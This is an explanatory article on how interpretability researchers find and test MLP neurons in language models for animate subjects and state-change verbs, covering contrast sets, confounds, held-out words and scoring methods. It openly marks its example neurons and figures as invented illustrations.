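# Neurons in language models that respond to animate subjects and state-change verbs: how they are found and what their selectivity means

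## What an MLP neuron is, and what an animal or state-change detector would be

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current ones are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons, each of which computes one number at every position in the text. Some neurons produce high numbers mostly for text with one kind of meaning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside such networks, look for these neurons because one with a plain meaning would be a part they could understand in a network that otherwise consists of billions of unlabelled numbers.

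The two neurons used as examples here are hypothetical. One responds to an animate subject, meaning a person or animal that is the grammatical subject, like the dog in "the dog slept". The other responds to a state-change verb, which describes something changing condition, such as "break", "melt" or "open". No single published study appears to report exactly this pair, so their behaviour and the numbers given for them are invented.

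### Inside the MLP layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, the attention part moves information between positions, in most text generators only from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

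Call x the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step that keeps its size in bounds. Neuron i has an input vector w_in,i, an output vector w_out,i and an offset b_i. Training sets all three, and they stay fixed afterwards. The neuron computes

a_i = σ(w_in,i · x + b_i)

and adds a_i · w_out,i to the residual stream. The dot between w_in,i and x means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum the products. The sum is large when x points in much the same direction as w_in,i. The symbol σ stands for the activation function; a common older choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The result, a_i, is the neuron's activation.

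*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a toy case with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. A second neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets about −3.02 from the same inputs, so ReLU sets it to zero and the neuron adds nothing to the layer's output. A real MLP layer does this for thousands of neurons at once and sums their output vectors.

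Because the MLP works on one position at a time, it matters where in the sentence a neuron fires. At "slept" in "the dog slept", the information that the subject is a dog can only have arrived through attention. At "dog", a left-to-right model has not yet processed the verb, so whatever the neuron computes there concerns a probable subject. An animate-subject neuron might therefore be active on the noun, the verb or both. A neuron's input and output vectors are also separate, so knowing what makes it fire does not establish what its firing does. It may detect one concept and write a related one. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin.

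### Gated neurons, and why the sign matters

Many recent models, among them the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, use a gated neuron with a second input vector. In the version that Gerstner and Schütze describe in most detail, and leaving out the offsets as they do, the activation is

a_i = Swish(w_gate,i · x) × (w_in,i · x)

and the neuron again adds a_i · w_out,i to the stream. Swish resembles ReLU, except that it dips slightly below zero when its input is weakly negative. The first factor acts roughly as a switch. The second can take either sign, and so can the product. Some constructed values:

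| w_gate,i · x | w_in,i · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −0.5 | −2 | 0.4 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.03 |

When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream, so one neuron can have two meanings, one for each sign. Suppose the gate vector detects a noun in subject position and the linear input vector separates living things (positive) from objects (negative). The neuron might reach 5.7 on "dog" in "the dog fell" and −5.7 on "vase" in "the vase fell", and stay near zero on nouns that are not subjects. Anyone who looked only at its highest activations would miss its response to objects. A smaller complication, shown in the third row, is that a weakly negative gate flips the activation's sign. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this makes a clear difference.

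### Animacy, subjects and agents

Animacy is the degree to which people perceive what a noun refers to as alive and sentient. Linguists usually describe a scale with humans above other animals and animals above inanimate things (de Swart and van Bergen, 2019, *Animacy and verbal information in V2 sentence processing*). *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio, Gay and colleagues, 2025) puts personal pronouns above all of these.

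People's own intuitions are different. Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, describes an experiment in which 126 English-speaking students rated 72 nouns. Dog and giraffe averaged above 95 out of 100, about the same as baby and mother, while teacher and queen averaged around 90, about the same as worm and fly. Li then measured word vectors from two older models, BERT and GPT-2, along an axis from the average object to the average animal. Animals ranked above humans in every layer of BERT, but the difference was not significant in the middle layers of GPT-2. This is weaker evidence than it seems about where the models place people, because an axis built from animals favors animals.

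A neuron could respond to any of these versions of animacy, and they are hard to tell apart in ordinary text. Gregorio and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label the English portion of their data, and counted 22,375 inanimate nouns, 3,085 human nouns and 849 nouns for other living things. In a sample like that, a neuron that responded to people but not to animals would look very much like an animacy neuron.

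The subject of a sentence is a grammatical position and need not be the agent, which is a role in the event. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, describes the linguist David Dowty's influential 1991 account, in which being an agent is a matter of degree. A participant is more of an agent the more of these four properties the verb implies: acting on purpose, being sentient, causing an event or a change in another participant, and moving relative to another participant. Dowty tentatively added a fifth, existing independently of the event. Someone who assassinates has all four main properties. Someone who sees is sentient but need not intend or cause anything, and linguists often call such a subject an experiencer instead.

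A subject can be alive without being the agent, as in "the dog was washed", or cause a change without being alive, as in "the storm broke the window". Across 11 languages, Gregorio and colleagues found that animate nouns are associated with the agent role and with early positions in the clause, but not necessarily with being the subject. A neuron that seems to respond to animate subjects may instead be responding to agents, or to nouns near the start of a sentence.

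### State-change verbs and the causative alternation

Levin (2008), in *The Root*, distinguishes two kinds of verb using the example of a vandal who breaks a shop window with a rock. "The vandal broke the window" entails that the window is no longer intact, but not how that happened. "The vandal hit the window" entails forceful contact and leaves the outcome open, so one can add that luckily there was no damage. Levin analyzes *break* as someone acting and, as a result, something becoming broken. She analyzes *hit*, *wipe*, *sweep* and *jog* as only an activity carried out in a certain manner.

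Many state-change verbs also take part in the causative alternation. In "the door opened", the object of "the boy opened the door" becomes the subject, and the boy isn't mentioned. The subject therefore changes from the agent to the theme, the participant that undergoes the change. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with verbs that merely drop their object. In both "the artist paints this door" and "the artist paints", the artist is the agent.

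Meaning and grammar match closely but not exactly. Levin and Rappaport Hovav (1994), in *A preliminary analysis of causative verbs in English*, place change-of-state verbs at the core of the causative alternation but list exceptions. *Kill* describes a change of state, yet "the politician killed" cannot mean that he died. *Ring* describes no change of state, yet we can say both "the postman rang the bell" and "the bell rang". Word endings don't reliably predict which verbs alternate either. In a dictionary count the paper cites, 46 of 84 verbs in *-en* alternated (*loosen*, *ripen*), but only 14 of 82 in *-ify*. Exceptions like *kill* and *ring* can help test what a neuron responds to. A neuron that follows meaning should fire on *kill* but not on *ring*, and one that follows the grammatical pattern should fire on *ring* but not on *kill*.

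The boundaries of the class are also open to dispute. The 1994 paper gives *cut* as a verb that does not alternate, while Levin's later handout quotes a climbing report in which a rope "cut on the rock". *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (Neu, Dillon and Erk, 2025) finds no agreement on a precise definition of agentivity, or of telicity, the property of having a natural endpoint. Linguists have not settled whether these are yes-or-no properties or matters of degree. If a neuron responds inconsistently to borderline verbs, they may just be verbs that linguists also classify inconsistently.

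### What a next-word predictor gains

English seldom marks animacy on the noun, but it restricts which verbs and adjectives go with which nouns, and a model that learns from text alone has to learn animacy from those restrictions. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) gave early evidence that transformers do this, and that they respond to shifts in animacy much as people do. Animacy helps predict the next word, since "wanted" is more likely to follow "the dog" than "the stone". Li lists subtler effects: English speakers prefer "John's book" to "the book of John", and they favour the passive when the thing acted on is more animate than the thing acting.

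Verb class helps predict whether an object follows. "Kim swept" can end there and "Kim broke" cannot, so after "Kim broke" a good predictor should move probability away from the full stop and towards words like "the" and "her". Verb class and animacy are most useful together. An object is very likely to follow "the boy opened", whereas the sentence may well be over after "the door opened". The subject's animacy is a strong hint about which half of the alternation is in use, but it isn't decisive, since "the key opened" also calls for an object.

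All this is a reason to expect the information somewhere in the model, but not necessarily in one neuron. A network can spread a distinction over many units, or predict fairly well using only learned associations between particular pairs of words.

### From early neuron findings to four claims

One reason to study single neurons is precedent. Feucht and Bau trace the practice back to image networks, where researchers found units for planes, heads and fur. Switching off a single "snow" unit in one scene classifier cut its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that MLP neurons in language models work as a key-value memory. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained small classifiers that could read only one neuron at a time, and found middle-layer neurons that picked out contexts such as Python code. In 2024, Voita and colleagues reported neurons that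 detect particular tokens. Gerstner and Schütze have since extended the study of individual neurons to gated ones, in 12 models.

Feucht and Bau repeat a warning from the 2023 work that a model's categories may not be the ones researchers test for. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large model might have separate neurons for acronyms, Python constants and shouting on the internet. Similarly, a model could have separate neurons for pets, professions and proper names instead of one for animacy.

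Someone who calls a unit "the animate-subject neuron" may be making any of four claims, each requiring stronger evidence than the last.

1. The neuron's strongest examples share the property. Of the twenty passages on which it fires hardest, say, nineteen have a person or animal as subject. This is cheap to check and proves little, since all nineteen might also begin with a name.
2. The neuron separates the property from matched controls. It fires more on "the dog fell" than on "the vase fell", and goes on doing so when other nouns and verbs take their place.
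3. The neuron responds to little else. Many neurons fail here because they are polysemantic, that is, they respond to several unrelated things; a leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than the model has dimensions.
4. The model uses the neuron for that property. If researchers set its activation to zero, predictions get worse where the animacy of the subject matters and hardly change elsewhere.

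The claims are ordered more by difficulty than by logic. A neuron that also fires on legal boilerplate may still affect the model's predictions for animate subjects, in which case the fourth claim is partly true although the third is false. The reverse also happens, when a neuron responds to animate subjects and nothing else but the vector it writes doesn't change any prediction.

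## Building test sentences that separate meaning from words and grammar

A contrast set is a collection of matched groups of sentences that differ in the property being tested and in as little else as possible. "The dog fell" and "the vase fell" could start a contrast set for animate subjects. This pair alone proves little, because a neuron that fires more on the first sentence might be responding to the word "dog", to animal nouns in any position, or to agents. These explanations predict different activations on other sentences, and building a contrast set mostly consists of finding those sentences. The example sentences and activations below are invented unless a source is named.

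### Crossing noun, position and voice

In a crossed design, each kind of noun appears in each position. "Hit" is a convenient verb because a dog or a ball can do it:

- The dog hit the ball.
- The ball hit the dog.
- The dog was hit by the ball.
- The ball was hit by the dog.

All four sentences contain both nouns, so the presence of "dog" can't explain a difference in a neuron's activation between them. The passive sentences separate subject from agent, because the dog in "the dog was hit" is the subject but not the agent. A neuron that responds to subjects should fire at "hit" in both "the dog hit" and "the dog was hit", while a neuron that responds to agents should fire only in the active sentence.

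The effect of position takes a little arithmetic. Suppose a neuron has these activations at the noun itself:

| Noun | As subject | As object |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| ball | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Animacy adds 3.5 in subject position and 0.2 in object position. The important number here is the difference between those effects, 3.3, which statisticians call an interaction. A neuron that responds to animal nouns in general might have values of 4.0 for animate subjects and 0.5 for inanimate ones, and 3.9 and 0.4 for the corresponding objects. Its animacy effect among subjects is also 3.5, but its interaction is zero. Testing only subjects would not distinguish the two neurons.

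The four sentences are flawed because an animate subject always comes with an inanimate second noun. Adding "the dog hit the cat" and "the ball hit the vase", with their passives, breaks this link. Ordinary clauses may rarely pair two nouns of the same animacy. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) asked people to guess the subject of a clause from its main words. In one experiment, only 56 of the 510 items had such a pair, and participants averaged 86.7 percent correct. If word meaning usually reveals the subject, a neuron that tracks only animals and people can appear to track subjects in ordinary text.

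Passive and intransitive sentences matter for a similar reason. Gregorio and colleagues found that the subjects of both are considerably less animate than those of active transitive verbs. A corpus therefore contains many sentences like "the dog hit the ball" and fewer like "the dog was hit", although the second kind is more informative.

### Which token to measure

Since a left-to-right model hasn't reached the verb at "dog", the activation there is the same whatever follows. This neuron's numbers come out very differently depending on where one looks:

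| Sentence | At the first noun | At "hit" | At the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog hit the ball. | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| The dog was hit by the ball. | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The ball hit the dog. | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The ball was hit by the dog. | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At the first noun, the neuron seems to respond to animate subjects regardless of voice. At "hit", it seems to respond to animate agents, and at the full stop it doesn't seem selective. The two values of 4.1 at the first noun have to be equal because both sentences begin "The dog", so measuring there could not have revealed an effect of voice.

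A sentence that begins with "The dog" might not have the dog as its subject, since it could continue "The dog food spilled" or "The dog's ball rolled". By "rolled", the model has the information to identify the ball as the subject, so a neuron that still fires there is probably responding to the nearest animal. The verb is usually the better place to test for an actual subject, but some verbs have the same form in the past tense and as a participle. In "The dog hit by the ball limped home", "hit" is a participle, and the ball hit the dog. Verbs with distinct forms, such as "bit" and "bitten", avoid this ambiguity.

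Summarizing a neuron's activation across the whole sentence in one number also causes problems. The maximum for "The ball hit the dog" includes the activation at "dog", which is not the subject. The average tends to be lower for passives because they are longer. It is safer to choose which token to measure before seeing any results, and to report the noun and the verb separately.

The same limit rules out some published sentence pairs. BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, contrasts "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" with a version ending in "picture". Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) point out in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* that everything before the last word is identical, so the model's next-word predictions at that point are the same for both sentences and can't be compared. They wrote their own passive pairs, in which the verb differs. The BLiMP pair could still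 be used to measure a neuron at the final noun.

### State-change verbs, with the word held fixed

The simplest test compares state-change verbs with activity verbs, as in "the boy broke the vase" and "the boy kicked the vase", or "the girl melted the chocolate" and "the girl stroked the cat". The subjects have to match, but the objects needn't if the measurement is taken at the verb, because the model hasn't processed them yet.

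Subjects are a particular problem with intransitive verbs. Neu and colleagues contrast *freeze*, which describes a change of state and involves little agency, with *play*, which is an agentive activity. If the test sentences are all like "the lake froze" and "the child played", a neuron for state change can't be distinguished from one for inanimate subjects. Crossing the two properties separates them:

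| Subject | State-change verb | Activity verb |
|---|---|---|
| Animate | The patient recovered. | The child played. |
| Inanimate | The lake froze. | The kettle whistled. |

A state-change neuron should fire at both verbs in the middle column, and an animate-subject neuron should fire at every verb in the "animate" row. One set of sentences can therefore test for both kinds of neuron.

Alternating verbs allow a tighter comparison, because the verb stays the same while its subject changes. A neuron that responds to state change should fire about equally at "broke" in "the boy broke the vase", "the storm broke the vase" and "the vase broke". If it fires much more after "the boy", the subject is also affecting its response.

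None of this rules out a neuron that has learned a list of words. Testing for that requires sentences that use the same verbs without a change of state. "Prices froze" is a tricky example because, although nothing turns to ice, prices that stop changing have arguably entered a new state. Verbs of size give clearer examples. A driver can say "after the bridge the road widened" about a road that hasn't changed in decades. The phrase about the bridge has to come first so that the model has processed it by the time it reaches the verb. When the object determines the verb's sense, the passive puts the object before the verb, as in "the plate was broken" and "the record was broken".

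Nouns that describe changes, such as "explosion" and "thaw", test whether a neuron responds only to verbs. A neuron that also fires on these nouns needs a broader name. The table shows how three different neurons should respond at the last word of each text.

| Text | Neuron for the word "widen" | Neuron for state-change verbs | Neuron for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last spring the council widened | fires | fires | fires |
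| After the bridge the road widened | fires | silent | silent |
| In the sun the ice melted | silent | fires | fires |
| At noon they heard the explosion | silent | silent | fires |
| At noon they heard the parade | silent | silent | silent |

It is hard to decide which verbs belong in the set. Neu and colleagues give two grammatical tests that *freeze* passes and *play* fails: English allows "the frozen lake" and "the lake froze solid", but not "the played child" or "the child played tired" (meaning that playing made the child tired). The first test only works for intransitive uses, since "the kicked ball" is also grammatical. Asking people to rate verbs doesn't easily solve the problem. In the earlier ratings that Neu and colleagues reanalyse, people judged verbs in isolation on a scale from 0 to 6, and their ratings for having a natural endpoint had a standard deviation of 1.8. It seems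 better to label whole sentences, because "roll" has no natural endpoint by itself but "roll downstairs" does.

### Confounds and controls

| Confound | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity | The neuron responds only to "dog" | Use many nouns and verbs, with each noun in every position |
| Word frequency | One class contains commoner words | Pair words with similar corpus counts |
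| Position | Subjects usually come early | Add openings: "After lunch in the park, the dog hit the ball" |
| Singular and plural | Animate nouns are more often plural | Keep the number the same within each pair |
| Topic | Animals appear in passages about pets or farms | Share the setting: "At the vet's, the dog fell" and "At the vet's, the scanner fell" |
| Children's-story style | "The dog chased the ball" resembles a picture book | Add news and legal text with animate subjects, and stories with inanimate ones |
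| Split words | A rare noun may take several tokens | Use single-token words, or measure the last piece of each word |

"Behind the dog, the ball rolled" separates coming early in the sentence from being its subject, because the animal comes first but the ball is the subject. Lengthening the opening doesn't fully separate the two. The row on plurals is based on Gregorio and colleagues' finding that nouns for people and other living things were plural considerably more often than nouns for inanimate things, in every language they could check.

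*When Language Models Fall in Love* distinguishes the animacy of a kind of thing from the animacy of an individual. Rocks are inanimate, for example, but a particular rock in a story may be alive. In "The rock sighed. Then the rock", a neuron that responds to the noun's usual animacy should not fire at either "rock". A neuron that uses context could fire at the second "rock" but not at the first, because nothing before the first suggests that the rock is alive.

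Some controls interfere with others. Crossing every noun with every verb produces nonsense like "the ball stroked the dog", and a neuron might respond to the oddity. Choosing verbs like "hit", which accept both animate and inanimate subjects, prevents much of this problem. Punzo and colleagues had another language model judge the plausibility of 20,000 sentence pairs and removed 3,695 of them. They also needed nouns and verbs that were single tokens in all four of their models, which cut the remaining 16,305 pairs to 9,532. Tokenizers tend to give common words a token of their own, so the filtered sentences provide less evidence about rare words.

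### Holding out whole nouns and verbs

A researcher who searches thousands of neurons for one that separates animals from objects will find some that do so by chance. Suppose each neuron responds to each word with a fixed strength unrelated to the word's meaning. With five animal words and five object words, there are 252 possible sets of five top-ranked words, so about one neuron in 252 would rank all five animals highest, or about 40 neurons in 10,000.

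The final test needs nouns and verbs that weren't used in the search. With five new animals and five new objects, an average of 0.16 of the 40 neurons that passed the search by chance would also pass the test, so usually none would. Writing a thousand more sentences with the same ten nouns doesn't remove these neurons. Splitting the sentences at random doesn't either, because "dog" would then appear in both the search and test sentences.

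All forms of a verb belong on the same side of the split between the search and the final test, so if "broke" was in the search, "broken" can't be in the test. Closely related words pose a similar but smaller problem, because a neuron found with "dog" may fire on "puppy" without responding to animals in general. A more demanding test therefore holds out a whole category, such as birds or professions. If a neuron found using animal words also fires on words for people, "animate" is a more reasonable name for it than "animal".

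Sentence patterns need the same treatment. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that distributed alignment search, an interpretability method that learns from labelled examples, was prone to overfitting when those examples covered a narrow range of language. Punzo and colleagues say their own work still needs stronger tests, including ones that use separate words or sentence frames.

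Invented words best separate meaning from known words, because the model cannot have learned anything about them in training. In *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020) added made-up verbs to BERT, which reads in both directions. They trained only the new word's weights, on one sentence type with the other content words hidden, then checked whether BERT predicted the verb in the partner sentence type. It did so 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It did worse on alternations that add or remove an object, such as the causative alternation. After learning a verb with an object, BERT often failed to predict it without one. These results measure BERT's predictions, so they don't show whether any neuron generalizes in the same way.

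A prompt can also teach a current model an invented verb without any training: "To dax is to grind something to powder, and to wug is to tap it gently. The boy daxed". Swapping the two definitions keeps nearly every word the same but reverses which verb describes a change. A state-change neuron should fire at "daxed" under the first definition and at "wugged" after the swap. If it doesn't, the neuron may not track state changes, or the model may not have learned the definition.

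### Existing sentence collections

The Blackbird Language Matrices described by Merlo and colleagues are a useful source of test sentences for state-change verbs. Each item is a puzzle with seven sentences that follow a pattern and eight candidates for the next one. In one puzzle, "The witch breaks an oath by chance" comes early and the correct final sentence is "An oath breaks by chance". The English change-of-state dataset has 9,000 puzzles in three equal groups. In the first group the words stay the same throughout a puzzle, in the second only the verb stays the same, and in the third everything varies.

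A neuron study would use only the sentences from the puzzles, and would have to discard deliberately wrong answers such as "An oath breaks the witch". The 9,000 puzzles use only 30 state-change verbs, so splitting the verbs in half leaves 15 for the final test. Breaking an oath is also figurative, so sentences about it are a poor choice for finding a neuron for physical change.

The object-dropping verbs used for comparison need more care, because several of them, including *clean*, *cook* and *mend*, also describe changes of state. *Bake* and *fry* are on the state-change list, so a neuron that responded to cooking in general would respond to verbs on both lists and wrongly look inconsistent. A smaller Blackbird dataset supplies a better control in *roll* and similar verbs. "The man rolled the dice" and "The dice rolled" alternate just as *break* does, but rolling moves the dice without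 changing their condition. The dataset was expanded automatically from 64 handwritten pairs, and the generated sentences need checking. Two human judges both gave "The numbers rolled into a pillow" the lowest score for plausibility.

For animacy, Gregorio and colleagues built a labelled dataset of 58,447 English sentences, 43,818 of them for training. The labels follow a noun's sense in context, so "bat" can be animate in one sentence and inanimate in another. Their classifier labelled text from treebanks, which are collections already annotated for grammar, so a researcher can search them directly for, say, animate subjects of passive verbs.

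The labels are too coarse for a study of graded animacy. One native speaker per language sorted the nouns in 102 sentences into humans, imaginary beings, animals, plants or bacteria, and inanimate things. Gregorio and colleagues then merged the three middle groups into one "animate" label, which covers grass and angels as well as dogs. This label is also the least reliable. In English, the classifier matched the human annotator on 78 percent of animate nouns, compared with 97 percent for humans and 100 percent for inanimate things. Proper names and third-person pronouns have no labels, which excludes subjects such as "Mary" and "she".

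Sentences that weren't written as tests don't come in matched pairs, so they can't replace a contrast set. They are probably most useful after testing with a contrast set, to check whether a neuron that responds differently to "the dog was hit" and "the ball was hit" makes the same distinction in ordinary text.

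## Ranking neurons by how well they separate the sentences

With a contrast set, a researcher can search every neuron in a model at once. GPT-2 small, an older model from OpenAI, has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 36,864 in total. The search runs as follows:

1. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations of all the neurons.
2. Reduce each sentence to one number per neuron.
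3. Score each neuron on how well those numbers separate two classes, such as animate and inanimate subjects.
4. Estimate how many neurons would score as well by chance.
5. Score the best neurons again on nouns and verbs that the search didn't use.

Different choices in steps 2 and 3 can put quite different neurons at the top of the list. As before, neurons without a named source are invented examples.

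### From a sentence to one number

The simplest measure of a neuron's response to a sentence is its activation at one token, such as the verb. For properties of longer stretches of text, researchers often average the activation over tokens. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to find neurons that respond to French, and warned that an average can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns.

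The sign of the activation matters too. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) takes the absolute value of each activation before comparing sentences. This catches units that become strongly negative, but it would miss a gated neuron like the earlier one, whose activations of 5.7 on "dog" and −5.7 on "vase" have the same absolute value. Taking the highest activation in each sentence usually discards negative values.

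Negative values can carry a lot of information. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neuron values before the activation function in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They picked the 1 percent of neurons in each layer whose values had the most unusual distribution, and set only the negative values to zero. Accuracy on two grammar benchmarks fell sharply. It fell much less when they did the same to 20 to 50 percent of the other neurons, enough to damage general word prediction equally. They didn't select the neurons for any grammatical property, so the result doesn't identify an animacy neuron. It is still a good reason to record values before the activation function as well as after it, since Swish never goes below about −0.28 and squeezes large differences between negative inputs into a narrow range.

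### Difference of means, Cohen's d and AUC

The most basic score subtracts a neuron's average activation on inanimate subjects from its average on animate ones. It depends on the neuron's scale, so a neuron with large, erratic activations can outrank one with small, reliable ones. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the typical spread within a class:

d = (m_animate − m_inanimate) / s

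Here m is a class average and, for classes of equal size, s is the square root of the average of the two variances.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the scale of a neuron's activations. The curve plots the share of animate sentences above a threshold against the share of inanimate ones above it, as the threshold moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen animate sentence has a higher activation than a randomly chosen inanimate one, with ties counting half. A neuron that ranks the sentences no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every animate sentence above every inanimate one has an AUC of 1.

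| Neuron | Animate mean | Inanimate mean | Spread within each class | Difference | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and erratic | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0, 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Small and reliable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| Fires only on "dog" | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.0, 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The figures for the top two neurons assume bell-shaped distributions. The third neuron has an activation of 20 in the 10% of animate sentences that contain "dog", and zero everywhere else. It ties for first by difference of means, and Cohen's d ranks it above the erratic neuron. AUC ranks it last, which seems right for a search for animacy, since it doesn't respond to nine-tenths of the animate subjects. But AUC only uses the order of the activations, so a neuron could reach an AUC of 1.0 with differences so small that its output hardly changes the residual stream.

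Kryvosheieva and colleagues rank units by Welch's t, which divides the difference in means by its standard error. When both classes have n sentences, t equals d multiplied by the square root of n/2, so t and d give the same ranking. But t also grows with n, so a large t doesn't necessarily mean that a unit separates the classes well. With 500 sentences per class, a d of 0.3 gives a t of 4.7, which is highly significant, but the corresponding AUC is only about 0.58.

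### Rare properties in ordinary text

A contrast set usually has equal numbers of each class, unlike ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires on 80 percent of animate-subject tokens and 2 percent of all others, and animate-subject tokens make up 1 percent of a text. In 10,000 tokens, it fires on 80 of the 100 animate subjects and on 198 of the other 9,900 tokens. Only 80 of its 278 firings, or 29 percent, are on animate subjects.

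That percentage is the neuron's precision. Its recall is the share of animate subjects on which it fires, 80 percent. F1 combines the two, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The following table compares the neuron's scores on a balanced set and on this text:

| Score | Balanced set | Animate subjects are 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in firing rate | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
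| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 98% | 29% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Average precision | 0.88 | 0.23 |

For 80 percent precision in this text, the neuron would have to fire on only 0.2 percent of other tokens instead of 2 percent.

Average precision, in the last row, doesn't require a firing threshold. It ranks all the tokens by activation, takes the precision at each animate subject, and averages those values. If three animate subjects among 300 tokens rank 5th, 10th and 20th, the precisions are 1/5, 2/10 and 3/20, which average 0.18. The AUC of the same ranking is 0.97. In 2020, Suau and colleagues ranked the units of transformers by average precision and called those that scored well on a concept its "expert units". A neuron that doesn't separate animate subjects from other tokens has an average precision of roughly the share of animate subjects in the data, so a score of 0.5 is no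 better than chance on a balanced set but high when animate subjects are rare.

Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 on their test data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which had been too rare among the randomly sampled comparison tokens to affect the score.

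Precision and recall can also show how a label is wrong. In the open model Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with high recall and low precision for passive verbs. It fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some participles that modify nouns. Another neuron had high precision and low recall for verbs, because it fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. A supposed state-change neuron with the same gap would fire on "the boy broke the vase" but not on "the vase was broken".

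Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores, mainly as ways of judging written descriptions of neurons. They took labels that matched a neuron well, then either removed half of the positive labels at random or added as many false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases, but difference of means often didn't fall when labels were missing. For example, if a neuron activates at 4 on animate subjects and zero elsewhere, and animate subjects are 1 percent of the text, removing half of the labels only lowers the difference from 4 to 3.98. The score therefore barely distinguishes "animal" from a narrower label that covers half of the animals.

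AUC also failed, whichever way Oikarinen and colleagues computed it, while F1 and correlation passed. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, passed in one version and was borderline in the other. In another test, on neurons with known functions, correlation did best. Most of the failures involved rare properties. When a neuron fired on more than a tenth of the inputs, nearly all the scores could detect the false labels. So AUC and Cohen's d are reasonable for a balanced contrast set, but a claim about ordinary text needs average precision, F1 or correlation.

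### Entropy across several classes

Some questions involve more than two classes, such as people, other animals, plants and objects. Activation-probability entropy measures how unevenly a neuron's firing is distributed among them. Tang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to find neurons specific to one language. For each class c, let p_c be the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero, and divide each p_c by the sum over all classes to get q_c. The entropy is

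H = −Σ q_c log₂ q_c

Lower entropy means higher selectivity. A neuron that fires in only one of the four classes has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often in all four has an entropy of 2.

The ranking depends on how the researcher defines the classes. A neuron that fires on 60 percent of people and 1 percent of everything else has an entropy of 0.35. If it also fires on 60 percent of animals, its entropy rises to 1.12, so a neuron for people ranks above a neuron for animacy. The score also ignores how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron that is slightly positive on objects and strongly positive on animals looks unselective. Dividing every firing rate by 100 leaves the entropy unchanged, so users of the method discard neurons that seldom fire.

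Finding no selective units is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a property. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati, 2026) tested a BERT model, trained only on Persian, on text in eight other languages. The entropy method assigned no units to English, although a classifier that used whole layers recovered a moderate amount of information about which tokens were English. The method assigned by far the most units to Japanese, perhaps because Japanese script differs so much from Persian script. These units were entries in the layers' output vectors, not MLP neurons, but a search of MLP neurons may likewise find none for animacy in a model that represents animacy across many of them.

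### Classifying with several neurons together

Sparse probing, the method of Gurnee and colleagues, looks for a small group of neurons that classify well together. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. It computes

z = b + w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k

and predicts "animate subject" when z is above zero. With k = 1, this is a threshold on the best single neuron.

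Trying every group soon becomes impossible, because one layer of GPT-2 small contains 4.7 million pairs of neurons and 4.8 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues first shortlisted neurons by difference of means. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best group on the shortlist. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated until k were left. They applied the method to over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured F1 on held-out text.

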